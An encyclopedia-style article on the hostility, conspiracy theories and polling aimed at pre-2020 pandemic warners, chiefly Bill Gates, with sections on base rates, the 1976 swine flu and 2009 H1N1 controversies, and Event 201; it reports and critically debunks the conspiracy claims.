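# Public backlash against people who warned of a pandemic before COVID-19

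## Pandemic warnings before 2020 and how much they predicted

Pandemic warners are people who said publicly, before December 2019, that a severe pandemic was likely and that governments were unready for it. There were a good many of them. Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder turned philanthropist, gave a talk on the subject in 2015. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) from 1984 to 2022, said in January 2017 that the incoming president would face a surprise outbreak. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm and the journalist Laurie Garrett wrote books about the danger. COVID-19 then killed millions of people and vindicated them, in the limited sense that an event of the kind they had warned of happened. (A vague or lucky forecast can vindicate a person just as well as a skilful one.)

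Several people who had correctly warned of a pandemic still became targets of threats, legal action and conspiracy theories. The easiest conspiracy theory to apply to someone who warned of an event is that they predicted it because they had planned it, caused it or secretly known about it. In the United States, the hostility also followed partisan polarization, the widening gap between supporters of different parties in what they believe or whom they trust.

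People disagree about why those who warned of a pandemic faced a backlash. Foresight may look suspicious in itself, or party leaders may have turned their supporters against the warners. People may have resented the power some warners held over burdensome policies, or noticed real mistakes and concealment. The answer matters to people who now warn about advanced AI. But we first need to know how good the pandemic warnings were, and most of them predicted less than they seemed to.

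### What a warning usually said

The last big official warning was *A World at Risk* (2019), published that September by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up. At the launch, WHO's director-general said a pandemic could kill as many as 80 million people and cost 5 percent of world output, and that the next influenza pandemic was a matter of "when, not whether". In the same speech, WHO's *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019), he admitted that "this is not a new message".

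In its first influenza pandemic plan, from 1999, WHO said the date of the next pandemic was impossible to anticipate, and expected "unparalleled tolls of illness and death" if a virus like that of 1918 returned. In June 2005 two US senators, Richard Lugar and the future president Barack Obama, published a newspaper article titled "Grounding a Pandemic". A month later Osterholm wrote in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that a pandemic was coming and could arrive "tonight, next year, or even ten years from now".

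Pandemic warnings repeat nearly the same claims each time, that an outbreak is certain, that nobody knows when it will come or which germ will cause it, and that preparing costs little compared with the damage. The National Academy of Medicine's *World at risk from deadly pandemics* makes the last claim in its usual form, that investing before a crisis saves both lives and money.

The argument about cost is the strongest of these, and it holds without the certainty that warners usually expressed. If a pandemic on the scale of 1918 comes once a century and costs 5 percent of a year's world output, the expected loss is 0.05 percent of output every year, or roughly $44 billion based on the 2019 world economy. Preparation that removed a tenth of that loss would be worth more than $4 billion a year, even with only a 1 percent chance of such a pandemic in any given year.

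The anthropologist Carlo Caduff studied these warnings as a genre. *After the next* (Caduff, 2018) lists thirteen press headlines about "the next pandemic" from 2004 to 2017. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Where Will the Next Pandemic Come From?" in both 2011 and 2017. Caduff objects that such a story can never end, because if the pandemic doesn't arrive, it is still coming, and if one does, another will follow. Caduff also quotes an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who feared that the agency would lose attention and money if the pandemic did not "hit soon", and that the country would let its guard down.

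*The pandemic perhaps* (Caduff, 2015) treated the American alarm over bird flu in 2005 as the framing of a catastrophe "that never occurred". This criticism is still relevant after COVID-19, because a forecast with no date cannot be proved wrong, so its coming true is weak evidence of skill. However, Caduff's method falls short by setting aside the content of the warnings to study their form, since anyone could have checked at the time whether governments were unprepared, as the warnings claimed.

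### Three claims and their base rates

People who warned of a pandemic tended to treat three different claims as one: that some new outbreak will come, that a pandemic will come within a few years, and that a pandemic will kill millions. Base rates, meaning how often each kind of event has happened in the past, show how differently these claims should be treated.

Take the outbreak claim. Fauci, as Healio's *Trump warned about inevitable infectious disease outbreak* (2017) reported, appealed to 32 years of experience at NIAID in saying there was "no doubt" about it. A reasonable list of notable new outbreaks in those years has seven entries:

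- H5N1 bird flu in Hong Kong (1997)
- West Nile virus in New York (1999)
- SARS (2003)
- H1N1 influenza (2009)
- MERS (2012)
- Ebola in West Africa (2014)
- Zika in the Americas (2015–16)

AIDS is not on it, since doctors had recognised the disease before Fauci took the job.

If such events arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is 1 − e^(−rate × years). Seven events in 32 years is a rate of about 0.22 a year, which gives a 58 percent chance of at least one during a four-year presidency.

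The model is crude, but it can be tested against the same list. Four of the eight presidential terms between January 1985 and January 2017 contained at least one of the seven outbreaks, while the model predicts between four and five. Its assumption of a steady rate is doubtful, because all seven outbreaks fall in the last 20 of the 32 years. A rate based on those 20 years raises the chance of at least one outbreak in a term to 75 percent. At either rate the forecast was likely to come true, but "no doubt" was too strong.

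Pandemics are rarer. The ones usually listed for the past century began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and all were influenza. The first three each killed a million people or more, and the 2009 pandemic probably killed fewer.

| Claim | Past events | Chance in 4 years | Chance in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notable new outbreak | 7 in 32 years | 58% | 89% |
| An influenza pandemic | 4 in about 100 years | 15% | 33% |
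| An influenza pandemic that kills at least a million | 3 in about 100 years | 11% | 26% |

The two lower rows rest on very few events. Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee that wrote WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). The committee called influenza "grossly predictable", in the sense that pandemics will keep occurring, but said that no one can predict when or where the next will occur or how severe it will be. Some people had seen a trend towards milder pandemics in the four on record, but the committee said that four observations are too few to support one.

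The same caution applies to forecasts that a pandemic is "due". In 1976 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote that influenza pandemics come every 11 years, which matches the gap between the 1957 and 1968 pandemics but no other gap on the list. The next pandemic came in 2009, 41 years after 1968. In a July 2005 editorial, the *New York Times* reasoned that the world might be due for another pandemic after 37 years without one. If pandemics occur at random, a long gap does not make the next one more likely.

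A correct forecast deserves more credit the less likely it was to come true by chance. Someone with no medical knowledge who, at every presidential inauguration from 1985 to 2013, predicted a surprise outbreak would have been right half the time. Someone who in 2016 staked their reputation on a pandemic within four years would have been right against odds of about six to one. Few warners made such a specific prediction, and those who came closest did not do well on the specifics. In 2007, Osterholm called H5N1 the likely strain of the next pandemic, but an H1N1 virus caused that pandemic in 2009.

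This arithmetic reduces the credit the warners deserve for their predictions, and it weakens claims of foreknowledge even more. Those claims treat a prediction as evidence of a plot, but it would be evidence only if innocent people rarely made similar predictions. Innocent people had been making this one for decades, in almost the same words, in years when no pandemic occurred.

The people who warned of a pandemic do deserve credit for saying the world was unprepared. This was more an assessment of existing conditions than a forecast, so they could make it without knowing anything about 2020. When WHO asked its 194 member states whether they had built the capacities a binding treaty required for detecting and reporting outbreaks, 128 replied. Of those, only 58 percent had national plans for meeting the requirements, and as few as 10 percent said the capacities were fully in place. Fineberg's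 committee concluded in 2011 that the world was "ill-prepared" and that a severe pandemic would put tens of millions of people at risk of dying.

### Swine flu, 1976

People who warned of pandemics faced hostility before COVID-19. In February 1976, a swine influenza virus similar to the 1918 virus was found among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and blood tests there showed that it had spread to more than 200 men. Most cases were mild. Richard Krause, who had become director of NIAID only weeks before the outbreak, mentions one or two deaths in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*.

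David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population. One reason to hurry was that manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the year's production, and once they slaughtered the roosters, they could not start again for months. President Gerald Ford announced the programme at a press conference with the famous polio vaccine scientists Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin.

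*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of what followed. The programme cost $137 million, but newspapers reported $1.9 billion, the total for the spending bill that included it. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims, and the public took this to mean that something was wrong with it. That summer, men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia died of a mysterious illness. Laboratories ruled out influenza within days, but some people, including journalists, saw the episode as a government attempt to increase demand for the vaccine.

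The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then found that more recipients than expected had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Swine flu had not spread, so the vaccine had no benefit to justify even a small risk, and officials stopped the campaign on 16 December. Four days later an opinion article titled "Swine Flu Fiasco" blamed political expediency and the self-interest of health bureaucrats. In February 1977 the new Carter administration's health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

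Sencer was not a neutral historian of the affair, but he and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating is open to "serious question and debate". In March 1976, one member of the government's vaccine advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it. In hindsight that looks like the better plan, and it would have kept most of the protection. Sencer and Millar still hold that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little.

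### H1N1, 2009

The next alarm was about a real pandemic, which Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, declared on 11 June 2009. The declaration triggered contracts under which governments bought vaccine. Most patients recovered quickly. By February 2010 WHO had counted about 16,000 laboratory-confirmed deaths, which seemed small beside the toll of earlier pandemics. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* points out that this comparison is unsound, because confirmed deaths are a small fraction of influenza deaths, while the older figures are statistical estimates of all excess deaths.

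Governments now held vaccine they could not use. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German physician and politician who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's assembly, led a motion to investigate drug companies' influence. The assembly's social affairs committee sought a debate on "False pandemics: a threat to health". According to CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic response ahead of Europe hearing* (2010), WHO called the accusation that the pandemic was fake "wrong and irresponsible".

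The more damaging criticism came that June in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) showed that the person who wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs was taking fees at the time from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu. The guidance told countries considering antivirals that they would need to stockpile them, and WHO published it without disclosing the payments. The names of the 16 members of the Emergency Committee that advised Chan were secret. In May 2009, WHO had also removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its description of a pandemic.

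Three weeks later, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted a resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), in which it complained of wasted money and "unjustified fears" and said WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger.

*WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) printed Chan's full letter replying to the BMJ. Chan wrote that "at no time, not for one second," had commercial interests entered the decision. WHO had finished the plan that defined the pandemic phases in February 2009, before anyone knew of the new virus, and had withheld the advisers' names to shield them from commercial pressure. Chan also pointed out that the June declaration had described the number of deaths as small.

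Fineberg's committee reviewed WHO's internal documents and found no evidence of commercial influence. If anything, WHO had delayed the declaration. Early reports had also been alarming, including one that 41 percent of 58 critically ill patients in Mexican hospitals that spring had died. Both sides were partly right about the definition of a pandemic. The official definition had always depended on spread alone, but a WHO web page had given a different one, and WHO changed the page without notice or explanation. The committee also faulted WHO for handling conflicts of interest too slowly. Five members of the Emergency Committee had declared potential conflicts, but the public did not learn of them until August 2010. Cohen and Carter had doubted that the review would be independent, because the chair of the Emergency Committee, John Mackenzie, sat on the review committee. He resigned before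 the review was finished.

Critics of WHO's handling of the 2009 pandemic accused it of faking a pandemic to enrich vaccine makers, a conspiracy theory for which nobody produced evidence. They also accused it of hiding its advisers' ties to industry, which it had done. Osterholm defended WHO in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010), where he spoke of "science witch hunts". This was fair to the scientists, since there was no evidence of misconduct by them, but he said little about the secrecy. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe thought the secrecy would make the public lose confidence in health agencies, and that this "may prove disastrous" if the next pandemic was much more severe.

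## Bill Gates: a 2015 talk reused as evidence of a plot

The best-known pandemic warning before COVID-19 was a roughly eight-minute talk Bill Gates gave at the TED conference in March 2015, when Ebola was still spreading in West Africa. Five years later, millions of people watched it, and some took it as evidence that Gates had planned the pandemic.

### What Gates said in 2015

Gates began with the barrel of food and water that his family had kept in the basement in case of nuclear war. According to Rev's *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*, he then said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be "a highly infectious virus rather than a war". (WHO later estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years.)

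Most of the talk was about Ebola, which had killed about 10,000 people. Gates complained that the world had no system at all for stopping epidemics. Nobody had a team of epidemiologists ready to travel. Case reports came in on paper, late and full of errors, and nobody had the job of looking at treatments. He said Ebola had stayed mostly in three countries because health workers did heroic work, because most patients are too ill to get out of bed by the time they are contagious, and because the virus happened not to reach many cities. The next virus might leave people well enough to board a plane while they were infectious. Gates showed a model in which an airborne virus like the one of 1918 killed more than 30 million people.

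Gates modelled his proposals largely on the military. He wanted a reserve corps of trained medical workers who could move with the armed forces, and rehearsals that he called "germ games, not war games". He also asked for better clinics in poor countries and more research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. He did not have a budget, but thought the cost would be small compared with the $3 trillion that the World Bank expected a worldwide influenza epidemic to destroy. He told the audience not to panic or hoard cans of spaghetti.

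The companion article, *The Next Epidemic* (Gates, 2015), appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 18 March. In it, Gates called the chance of a much more infectious epidemic in the next 20 years "significant". A longer version, on the US Senate appropriations committee's website, covers points he left out of the talk. He wanted a global institution with enough authority to coordinate the response, and a shared database of cases that did not depend on each country's permission. He suggested that researchers use mobile phone records, with privacy safeguards, to track how people move. He also worried that democratic countries would be too slow to restrict travel and gatherings.

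Gates was more careful in parts of the article than in the talk. On stage he said nobody had tried treating Ebola patients with plasma from survivors' blood. In the article he wrote that a few patients in West Africa had received it by the end of 2014, and that his foundation had been working since September to get the equipment there.

Gates did not predict COVID-19 in any detail, and he gave no year. He thought influenza was the most likely known cause of a large epidemic, but he allowed for a germ nobody had seen before and gave SARS as an example. He expected a natural epidemic to start in a poor country with no disease surveillance, a description that does not fit Wuhan well. He thought a vaccine against an unfamiliar germ would probably take at least a year longer than the Ebola vaccines, but Britain began COVID-19 vaccinations in December 2020, less than a year after the disease was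 first reported.

Gates's 20-year window was sensible but unremarkable. At the past century's rate, the chance of at least one influenza pandemic in any 20 years is 55 percent, or 45 percent for one that kills at least a million people. "Significant" is a fair word for either figure. The useful part of his warning was the list of missing preparations. For example, he asked for an analysis of which supplies would run short in a severe epidemic, and named face masks and protective suits.

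The press treated Gates's recommendations as good advice. KFF's *In 2 Op-Eds And TED Talk, Bill Gates Outlines Steps* compiled respectful coverage from the BBC and *The Hill*. GBH (2015), a public broadcaster in Boston, published a friendly summary that disclosed the Gates Foundation's support for National Public Radio.

### How the talk became evidence of a plot

Wakabayashi, Alba and Tracy (2020), in *Bill Gates, at Odds With Trump on Virus, Becomes a Right-Wing Target*, traced the first claim that Gates had known about the pandemic in advance to a tweet of 21 January 2020, rather than to the talk. Their *New York Times* report, which Gulf News reprinted as *'Creator of COVID-19'*, attributes the tweet to a YouTube personality linked to QAnon, a movement whose followers believe that Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of sex traffickers in government. The tweet cited a coronavirus patent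 belonging to the Pirbright Institute, a British research group that had received Gates Foundation money. The patent concerned a possible vaccine for a different coronavirus, which infects poultry. Two days after the tweet, the conspiracy website Infowars told its readers that the patent covered "the deadly virus".

The microchip story began on March 18, when Gates answered questions on Reddit and predicted that people would one day carry a digital record of their health. *Dynamics of the Negative Discourse Toward COVID-19 Vaccines* points out that he did not suggest a microchip. The next day, a website called Biohackinfo.com claimed that he planned to use a coronavirus vaccine to monitor people with an injected chip. Within two days, people were watching a YouTube video about the idea. It eventually received nearly two million views, according to George Washington University's IDDP, in *The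 epic battle against coronavirus misinformation and conspiracy theories*.

Better-known people then took it up. On 7 April Laura Ingraham, a Fox News host, shared a theory about Gates's motives for wanting to record who had received a vaccine, and commented that digital tracking "has been a dream of the globalists for years". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine campaigner who became US health secretary in 2025, posted a cartoon of Gates smiling with a syringe. Roger Stone, a friend and former adviser of Trump, said in a radio interview that it was open to debate whether Gates "played some role in the creation and spread of this virus". The *New York Post* covered the interview without correcting him.

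Gates began criticizing the government in the same weeks. In the *Washington Post* on 31 March he wrote that the United States had "missed the opportunity to get ahead" of the virus. He avoided naming Trump, but their relations were already poor. In 2018 footage had emerged of Gates telling his foundation's staff, to laughter, that Trump had twice asked him whether HIV and HPV were different. On 14 April 2020 Trump announced a halt to US funding for WHO, and the next day Gates called this ill advised. An opponent of vaccines posted a film poster altered to read "Kill Bill Gates" and urged people to flood the comments on his Instagram account. A message from Gates thanking health workers drew more than 14,000 comments that day.

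The conspiracy theory was already ten weeks old when the *Washington Post* article appeared, so the dispute with Trump cannot have started it but probably helped it grow. Zignal Labs, a media analysis company, found that mentions of false theories about Gates peaked in April at 18,000 a day.

From February to April, Zignal counted 1.2 million mentions of these theories on social media and television, more than for any other coronavirus falsehood it tracked and a third more than for the claim that 5G radio waves made people ill. Wakabayashi and colleagues also counted more than 16,000 Facebook posts, which drew nearly 900,000 likes and comments. The ten most popular YouTube videos spreading false claims about Gates in March and April had almost 5 million views. The 2015 talk had gained 25 million views.

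These figures measure attention rather than belief. A count of mentions can include people who were reporting on a theory or mocking it. The 25 million new views must also have included many from people who just wanted to see Gates give a warning that proved correct five years later.

In *Topics in Antivax and Provax Discourse*, Zaidi, Ye and colleagues (2023) collected 75 million English-language tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, posted between March 2020 and March 2021. They trained a language model to sort the tweets into those for and against vaccines. On 9 April 2020, 96 percent of the tweets against vaccines were about Gates. Over the year, many people claimed that someone had orchestrated the pandemic to create a market for vaccines, and they often connected this claim with the 2015 talk.

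The 96 percent amounts to only 3,697 tweets, while the full set has more than 10 million against vaccines. When the researchers checked the most shared of the hostile tweets they had filed under Gates, about 15 percent did not belong there, including some about legislative bills or Bill Clinton. They suggest that Gates's appearance on *The Daily Show* on 2 April set off the surge, but Ingraham's tweet, two days before the peak, seems at least as likely a cause. They also found that Gates's later attempts to explain himself appeared only to produce more hostile tweets.

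### How many people believed it

On 20 and 21 May 2020, YouGov asked 1,640 American adults for Yahoo News whether it was true that Gates planned to put microchips into people through mass COVID-19 vaccination and then track them with a digital ID. Among Republicans, 44 percent called this true and 26 percent false. Among Democrats, 19 percent called it true and, according to The Star (2020), 52 percent called it false. That leaves about 30 percent of each party unsure. FlowingData's *Based on poll, a lot of people think Bill Gates is plotting* (2020) reports that 40 percent of all adults called it false and 32 percent were unsure, which leaves 28 percent who thought it true.

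Half of those who relied mainly on Fox News for television news believed the statement, against 15 percent of MSNBC's viewers. Daring Fireball's *Yahoo News/YouGov Poll Shows Coronavirus Conspiracy Theories Spreading on the Right* (2020) quotes Andrew Romano, who reported the poll for Yahoo News, as writing that neither Fox nor Trump had promoted the story. Ingraham's tweet makes this doubtful for Fox. If Romano was right about Trump, 44 percent of Trump's 2016 voters came to believe the story without hearing it from him. Party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders or friendly media about what supporters should think, can evidently come from people well below the top of the party.

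Other pollsters found fewer believers when they asked about different claims. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, asked Americans about the same statements in June 2020 and May 2021 and found that agreement fell. In the same week as the American microchip poll, Essential Report's *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (2020) found that 13 percent of respondents in Australia thought Gates had helped create and spread the virus. A later American poll, reported in The Week's *51 percent of unvaccinated individuals think the COVID-19 vaccine contains a microchip*, asked about a claim that blamed the government and did not mention Gates.

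| Poll | Statement | Called it true or agreed |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, May 2020 | Gates wants to use vaccination to implant tracking microchips | 28% |
| Essential Report, Australia, May 2020 | Gates played a role in creating and spreading the virus | 13% |
| Uscinski and colleagues, US, June 2020 and May 2021 | Gates is behind the pandemic | 13%, then 10% |
| Uscinski and colleagues, US, June 2020 and May 2021 | The virus is a pretext for putting tracking devices in our bodies | 18%, then 12% |
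| The Week, US, July 2021 | The US government is using the vaccine to microchip people | 20% |

The partisan gap persisted after interest in Gates faded. Must Read Alaska's *Conspiracy polling* reported an Economist/YouGov poll in which 29 percent of Trump voters and 8 percent of Joe Biden's voters believed the government version of the claim. In Britain, where the story was not tied to a similar party dispute, King's College London found that 9 percent of people believed the microchip claim about Gates, rising to 19 percent among those aged 16 to 34.

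All of the American polls probably overstate belief somewhat. They used online panels that people choose to join, some members of these panels answer carelessly, and respondents can easily tick "true" just to show dislike for Gates. But even if the real figure for May 2020 was half of what YouGov found, it would be more than 30 million American adults.

### Why Gates was an easy target

Many people warned of a pandemic, but almost none besides Gates were accused of injecting microchips. Several things about him suited a conspiracy theory, and most had little to do with his being right about a pandemic.

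Gates was worth more than $100 billion, and nearly everyone knew his name. *"Thought I'd Share First" and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets* quotes the political scientist Joseph Uscinski as saying that conspiracy theories often "are about accusing powerful people of doing terrible things". Whitney Phillips, who taught digital ethics at Syracuse University, told the *New York Times* that Gates could serve as "an abstract boogeyman". The financier George Soros had long filled this role for the American right.

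Gates also paid for vaccines through his foundation, which had an endowment of $46.8 billion in 2018. The foundation distributed vaccines in poor countries, promoted contraception and funded genetically modified crops. Well before 2020, this work had led to rumours that Gates wanted to reduce the world's population by harming the poor. The rumours drew on a 2010 TED talk in which he said that better vaccines and health care could lower population growth. He meant that parents have fewer children when they expect the children to survive, so vaccines slow population growth by saving lives. According to Good Morning America, the earliest online theories about the coronavirus reused these older "population control" themes, with Gates and Soros as the villains.

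The fear of surveillance was newer. Gates had talked about digital certificates, and *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* lists other material that believers combined with the 2015 talk, including a digital identity programme, a 2019 pandemic simulation, and a patent on a cryptocurrency system that used data from the human body and had three sixes in its number. *COCO*, a study of conspiracy theories on Twitter, gives a simpler reason why the microchip story became attached to Gates in particular: his name already made people think of the word "Microsoft". The researchers only suspect this, and it seems hard to test, but it is plausible.

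Believers would have found much more to alarm them in the long version of the 2015 article than in the talk. It includes the phone records, the powerful global institution, an admiring remark about China's restrictions during SARS, and a mention of Moderna, which later made a COVID-19 vaccine, as a company whose research could become important. A person could reasonably object to several of those ideas. But the article fits poorly with the alleged plot, since a man planning a secret pandemic would have had little reason to publish proposals in a medical journal for stopping one.

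### Criticism that needs no plot

People in global health had worried for years that Gates, an unelected private citizen, had the power to decide which diseases the world worked on. In 2017 *Politico* published an article called "Meet the world's most powerful doctor: Bill Gates", which PolitiFact listed among its sources when it checked a rumour about him in April 2020.

WHO is the usual example of the Gates Foundation's influence. Member countries' fixed dues covered less than a fifth of WHO's budget in these years, and most of the rest came from donors who specified how WHO should spend it. The foundation was the second-largest donor in 2018 and 2019, after the United States, and much of its money was for eradicating polio. A donor of that size can influence WHO without giving orders, because WHO hires staff and builds programmes where there is money, and problems that interest no rich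 donor get less attention. In April 2020 Gates argued, rightly, that a pandemic was a bad time to cut WHO's funding, but he was defending an agency over which his own foundation had unusual influence.

Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, made a similar complaint about research in a 2007 memo to Margaret Chan. He wrote that the foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling a diversity of views. He thought that leading scientists had become a "cartel" whose members' funding was tied together, which made it difficult to get an independent review of anyone's work. Kochi was combative and had an interest in protecting WHO's authority, but the problem he described is real wherever a single funder pays for most of a field.

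Gates's account of the Ebola response can be read as supporting his critics. In the long version of the 2015 article, he recalled hearing that health workers were overheating in their protective suits. He asked a group who worked for him on keeping vaccines cold to work on cooling people, and within days they had found suitable equipment. Nobody had a process for getting it to the treatment centres, so the team arranged its own. Gates told the story to show, correctly, that public institutions were missing. A critic would add, also correctly, that without them, whoever has money and engineers sets the priorities. Gates even proposed that "some combination of foundations and technology companies" pay for the database of cases.

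The sharpest dispute during the pandemic was over vaccine patents. In 2020 Oxford University first offered to let any manufacturer make its COVID-19 vaccine, then gave exclusive rights to the drug company AstraZeneca after the Gates Foundation urged it to find an experienced partner. That October, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Gates opposed the suspension, telling Sky News in April 2021 that sharing vaccine recipes would not help because supply was limited by how few factories in the world could make the vaccines safely, not by intellectual property rights.

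He was probably right about the first half of 2021, since a company that had never made such a vaccine could not have started in a few weeks. The argument is weaker for the following years, and it doesn't show that companies should have kept their methods to themselves. The foundation changed its position sooner than Gates did. In May 2021, a day after the US government backed a waiver, the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that it supported a narrow one for the duration of the pandemic.

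In his January 2023 annual letter, Suzman acknowledged that the foundation's money and voice gave it access that many others lacked, and said it would keep using them to promote solutions that save lives. This is candid, but it doesn't answer the critics' question of who gets to choose the solutions.

The false claims made this discussion harder. The tweets that Zaidi and colleagues filed under "big pharma" included both complaints about vaccine makers' profits and refusal to license vaccines openly, and claims that someone had created the pandemic for business. The researchers judged that 10 to 15 percent of all the tweets against vaccines expressed genuine concerns. When Suzman commented on the rumours in April 2020, he rightly called it "distressing" that people were spreading misinformation, but he did not address the arguments about the foundation's power.

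### Gates's standing since 2020

The pandemic damaged Gates's general reputation less than the volume of abuse would suggest. In YouGov's international surveys of the most admired men, he came first in 2019 and second, behind Barack Obama, in both 2020 and 2021. These surveys cover dozens of countries, so they rule out a worldwide collapse in his reputation but are a poor guide to what American Republicans thought of him.

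His later troubles had other causes. He and Melinda French Gates announced their divorce in May 2021, and public attention turned to his affairs and his acquaintance with Jeffrey Epstein. Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor, died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. French Gates said in 2022 that she "did not like" her former husband's meetings with Epstein.

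Gates met Epstein in 2011 and says he ended contact in December 2014, three months before the TED talk. He says he hoped Epstein would bring in billions of dollars for global health. Gates's name appears more than 3,000 times in the documents on Epstein that the US Justice Department released, according to PBS's *Bill Gates appears for Jeffrey Epstein interview. Here's what we know* (2026). No survivor of Epstein's abuse has publicly accused Gates of wrongdoing.

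On 10 June 2026 Gates voluntarily gave the House Oversight Committee a private interview that lasted nearly six hours, according to his spokesperson in GeekWire. In his opening statement he called his meetings with Epstein a "grave error in judgement" and said he had never seen any sign of continuing crimes. He also said that Epstein had tried to use knowledge of his affairs, mixed with lies, to pressure him into resuming contact. The committee published the transcript 13 days later, according to its announcement, *Oversight Committee Releases Gates and Groff Transcripts* (2026).

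In July the foundation released a three-page summary of a review it had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. According to Pollard's Associated Press report, *The Gates Foundation met with Epstein about 30 times despite staff concerns* (2026), the lawyers counted roughly 30 meetings between Epstein and either Gates or his staff from 2011 to 2014. They found no evidence that the foundation had paid Epstein or broken the law, but they found that employees had repeatedly warned Gates about the risk to his reputation. Gates had told Congress that he knew of Epstein's "prior legal issues" without fully understanding the crimes. The lawyers concluded that he knew when the conversations began that the conviction was for a sex-related offence, according to KIRO 7's *Bill Gates ignored repeated warnings about Epstein, independent Gates Foundation review finds* (2026).

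The investor Warren Buffett, for years the foundation's largest outside donor, left it out of his annual gifts that month. He called the association with Epstein "distasteful" but said his decision had more to do with his confidence that his children could manage his fortune.

None of this, including the congressional interview, was backlash for warning about a pandemic. It also means that simply comparing Gates's popularity before 2020 with his popularity now can't isolate the pandemic's effect. Newspapers had reported the Epstein connection by October 2019, before COVID-19 was known, and by April 2020 some conspiracy theorists were using it to argue that a global elite had created the virus. The strongest evidence for a separate effect of the pandemic is the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the microchip poll, because a scandal that both parties knew about does not easily explain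 why one party was more than twice as ready to believe the story.

In August 2026, when Gates published an essay on the dangers of AI, the Axios reporter Ina Fried asked him whether the Epstein affair would lead people to dismiss his arguments. In *Gates confronts the Epstein questions hanging over his AI push* (Fried, 2026), he compares the affair to Microsoft's antitrust trial, when his promotion of personal computers was "somewhat reduced", and to his divorce, which he says did the same to his work on African health. He does not mention the pandemic.

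## Event 201 and Marc Van Ranst: preparation presented as planning

In his 2015 talk Gates asked for "germ games", and on 18 October 2019 his foundation helped hold one. Event 201 was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through their response to an invented coronavirus pandemic. About ten weeks later, health officials in Wuhan reported the first cases of COVID-19, and some people concluded that the organisers had known what was coming.

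In Belgium, the virologist Marc Van Ranst faced a similar accusation over a lecture he gave in January 2019 about handling the press during a flu pandemic. The exercise and the lecture were preparation for a pandemic, not forecasts of one, but the accusers treated them as evidence of a plan to start or exploit one.

### The exercise

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research group, ran the exercise with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for it. The name comes from an estimate that the world has about 200 epidemics a year, which would make a severe pandemic number 201. According to the center's *Event 201*, 15 players spent three and a half hours in a New York hotel watching invented news broadcasts, hearing briefings and discussing what governments and companies should do. The players included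 George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency; Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA; and executives from Johnson & Johnson and Lufthansa, but not Gates.

Event 201 was held openly. Three days beforehand, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the players' names and invited the public to watch online, in *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019). In early November, the university's news site ran an article by Pearce (2019), *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*.

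In the scenario, a bat virus infects pigs and then farmers in Brazil. It spreads slowly until it reaches the crowded, poor districts of South America's largest cities, and air travellers then carry it to Portugal, the United States, China and everywhere else. *CAPS* (Adalja and Warmbrod, 2019), the fact sheet on the invented disease, describes a relative of SARS that people with mild symptoms can spread more easily. Half of all patients need hospital care and 14 percent of those die, for an overall death rate of 7 percent.

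*Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019) describes the simple model that produced the death toll. It placed one to four infected travellers in each of 300 large cities and simulated a separate outbreak in each city. Each patient infected 1.7 others on average, and after 18 months the simulated deaths reached 65 million. At a 7 percent death rate, that implies about 930 million infections, or about one person in eight worldwide.

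Rivers called the figures conservative because they covered only the cities in the model. However, the model also assumed that people would not change their behaviour as deaths mounted. In real outbreaks they do, which slows the spread. The model was meant to give the players something to discuss, and Eric Toner, who led the exercise, told Nautilus in *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* (2020) that it was "relatively crude" and that its errors became very large as the exercise went on.

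| | Event 201's invented virus | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First outbreak | Pig farms in Brazil | Wuhan, China |
| People infected by each patient | 1.7 | 2 to 2.5, on early estimates |
| Death rate | 7% | Under 1% of infections |
| Spread by people with mild symptoms | Yes | Yes, and by people with none |
| Deaths | 65 million in 18 months | About 15 million in two years |
| Vaccine | None in the first year | In use within a year |

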